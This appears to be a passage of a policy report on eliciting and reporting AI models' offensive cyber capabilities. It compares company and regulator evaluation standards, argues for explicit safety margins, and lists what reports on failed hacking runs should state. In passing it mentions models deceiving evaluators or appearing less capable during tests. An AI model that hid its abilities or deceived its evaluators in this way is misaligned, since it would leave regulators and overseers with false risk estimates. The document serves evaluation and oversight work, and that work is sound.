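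Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise underestimation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely misusers. Possible measures include more computing power during the test, better scaffolds and tools, and further training. Matching likely misusers is close to the definition of capability above, because it ties the test to what an attacker could do. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), permits less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk, which a handful of failed runs would rarely do. METR's model framework for companies, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and adds "appropriate safety margins".

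Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become less specific on this point. The May 2025 version allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic instead relies on published risk reports and promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. The policy's main text sets no minimum standard for elicitation. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but no separate threshold for hacking.

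A company's promise to put effort into its evaluations is hard to check, and companies do miss basic steps. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out simple techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought a large underestimate was unlikely and began tracking such gaps.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish results from different tests. OpenAI runs each CTF exercise 16 times and reports the chance of success within 12 attempts, which suits an attacker who can retry. On a benchmark of flaws in web applications, it gives the agent neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gives the model's score as 0% on CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete attacks. The two companies' headline scores therefore reflect different attackers as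 well as different models.

### How large should the safety margin be?

A safety margin means acting as though a model were more capable than the tests showed. The case for a large one is that missed capability costs more than a false alarm. If M is the cost of missing a dangerous capability, F is the cost of a false alarm and p is the probability that the capability exists, precautions are worthwhile when:

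p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a real offensive capability does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions make sense once the probability of that capability exceeds about 5%. A miss is especially harmful with an open-weight model because nobody can reverse the release. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that governments should treat the growth of these capabilities as an urgent national security risk. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the risks had started to materialise, but also saw the hurried repairs as a sign that the system was working.

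Critics of large margins reply that false alarms do harm. Safeguards also stop defenders, and the provider cut short some of Lovelace and colleagues' early runs by blocking hacking requests before it had approved the research. Exaggeration can also mislead the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says that company announcements about autonomous hacking have fuelled speculation. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who found it unclear how much people had helped the model find flaws, and under what conditions it had found them. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question after critics called Wiblin's explainer too alarmist.

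A very large margin also makes testing pointless, because every model then counts as dangerous whatever its score. The better argument for caution is that underestimating capability does more harm than overestimating it, which justifies acting on uncertain evidence but not inflating it. An evaluator should therefore report the measured result and the margin separately. If the evaluator doubles a score without saying so and a regulator doubles it again, the final estimate is four times the measurement, which neither intended.

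### What should a report state about its failed runs?

A pass rate alone doesn't let a reader judge any of this. For failed runs, an evaluation report should also state:

- the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the budget and the number of runs
- any hints the agent received, any protections the evaluator switched off, and whether anyone was defending the target
- how each run ended, with refusals and technical faults kept apart from failures by the agent
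- how far each run got, and the evidence for it
- the highest success rate compatible with the failures
- which changes the evaluator tried without success, and which changes within an attacker's reach remain untested

Lovelace and colleagues show how to classify the endings. They separate stalled runs from runs that an outside problem interrupted, and keep the last part of every stalled transcript so that others can check the label. They also exclude runs that reached a budget limit while still making progress. That makes sense when studying how agents reason, but a capability report should still list those runs because they are the most likely to succeed with a larger budget.

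Yu and colleagues record progress by dividing an attack into five phases: finding the target, confirming the flaw, meeting the preconditions, using the flaw and verifying the result. They set the milestones and required evidence for each task in advance. AISI asks its researchers to record negative results as well as positive ones, so that others don't repeat unsuccessful changes.

Suppose a model fails all ten of its runs on a simulated company network with 32 steps. A useful report would describe how each run ended. Seven stalled at step 9, two reached the limit of 100 million tokens while still advancing, and one ended when the target crashed. The nine valid failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 28% in this setup. When the evaluator forked the stalled runs, the agent passed step 9 in three of the seven copies where it was asked to reconsider, and in none of the seven where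 it was told only to carry on. The network had no defenders, and nobody tried a scaffold with better memory. Reporting only "0 out of 10" would omit that the model can pass the step where most of its runs ended.
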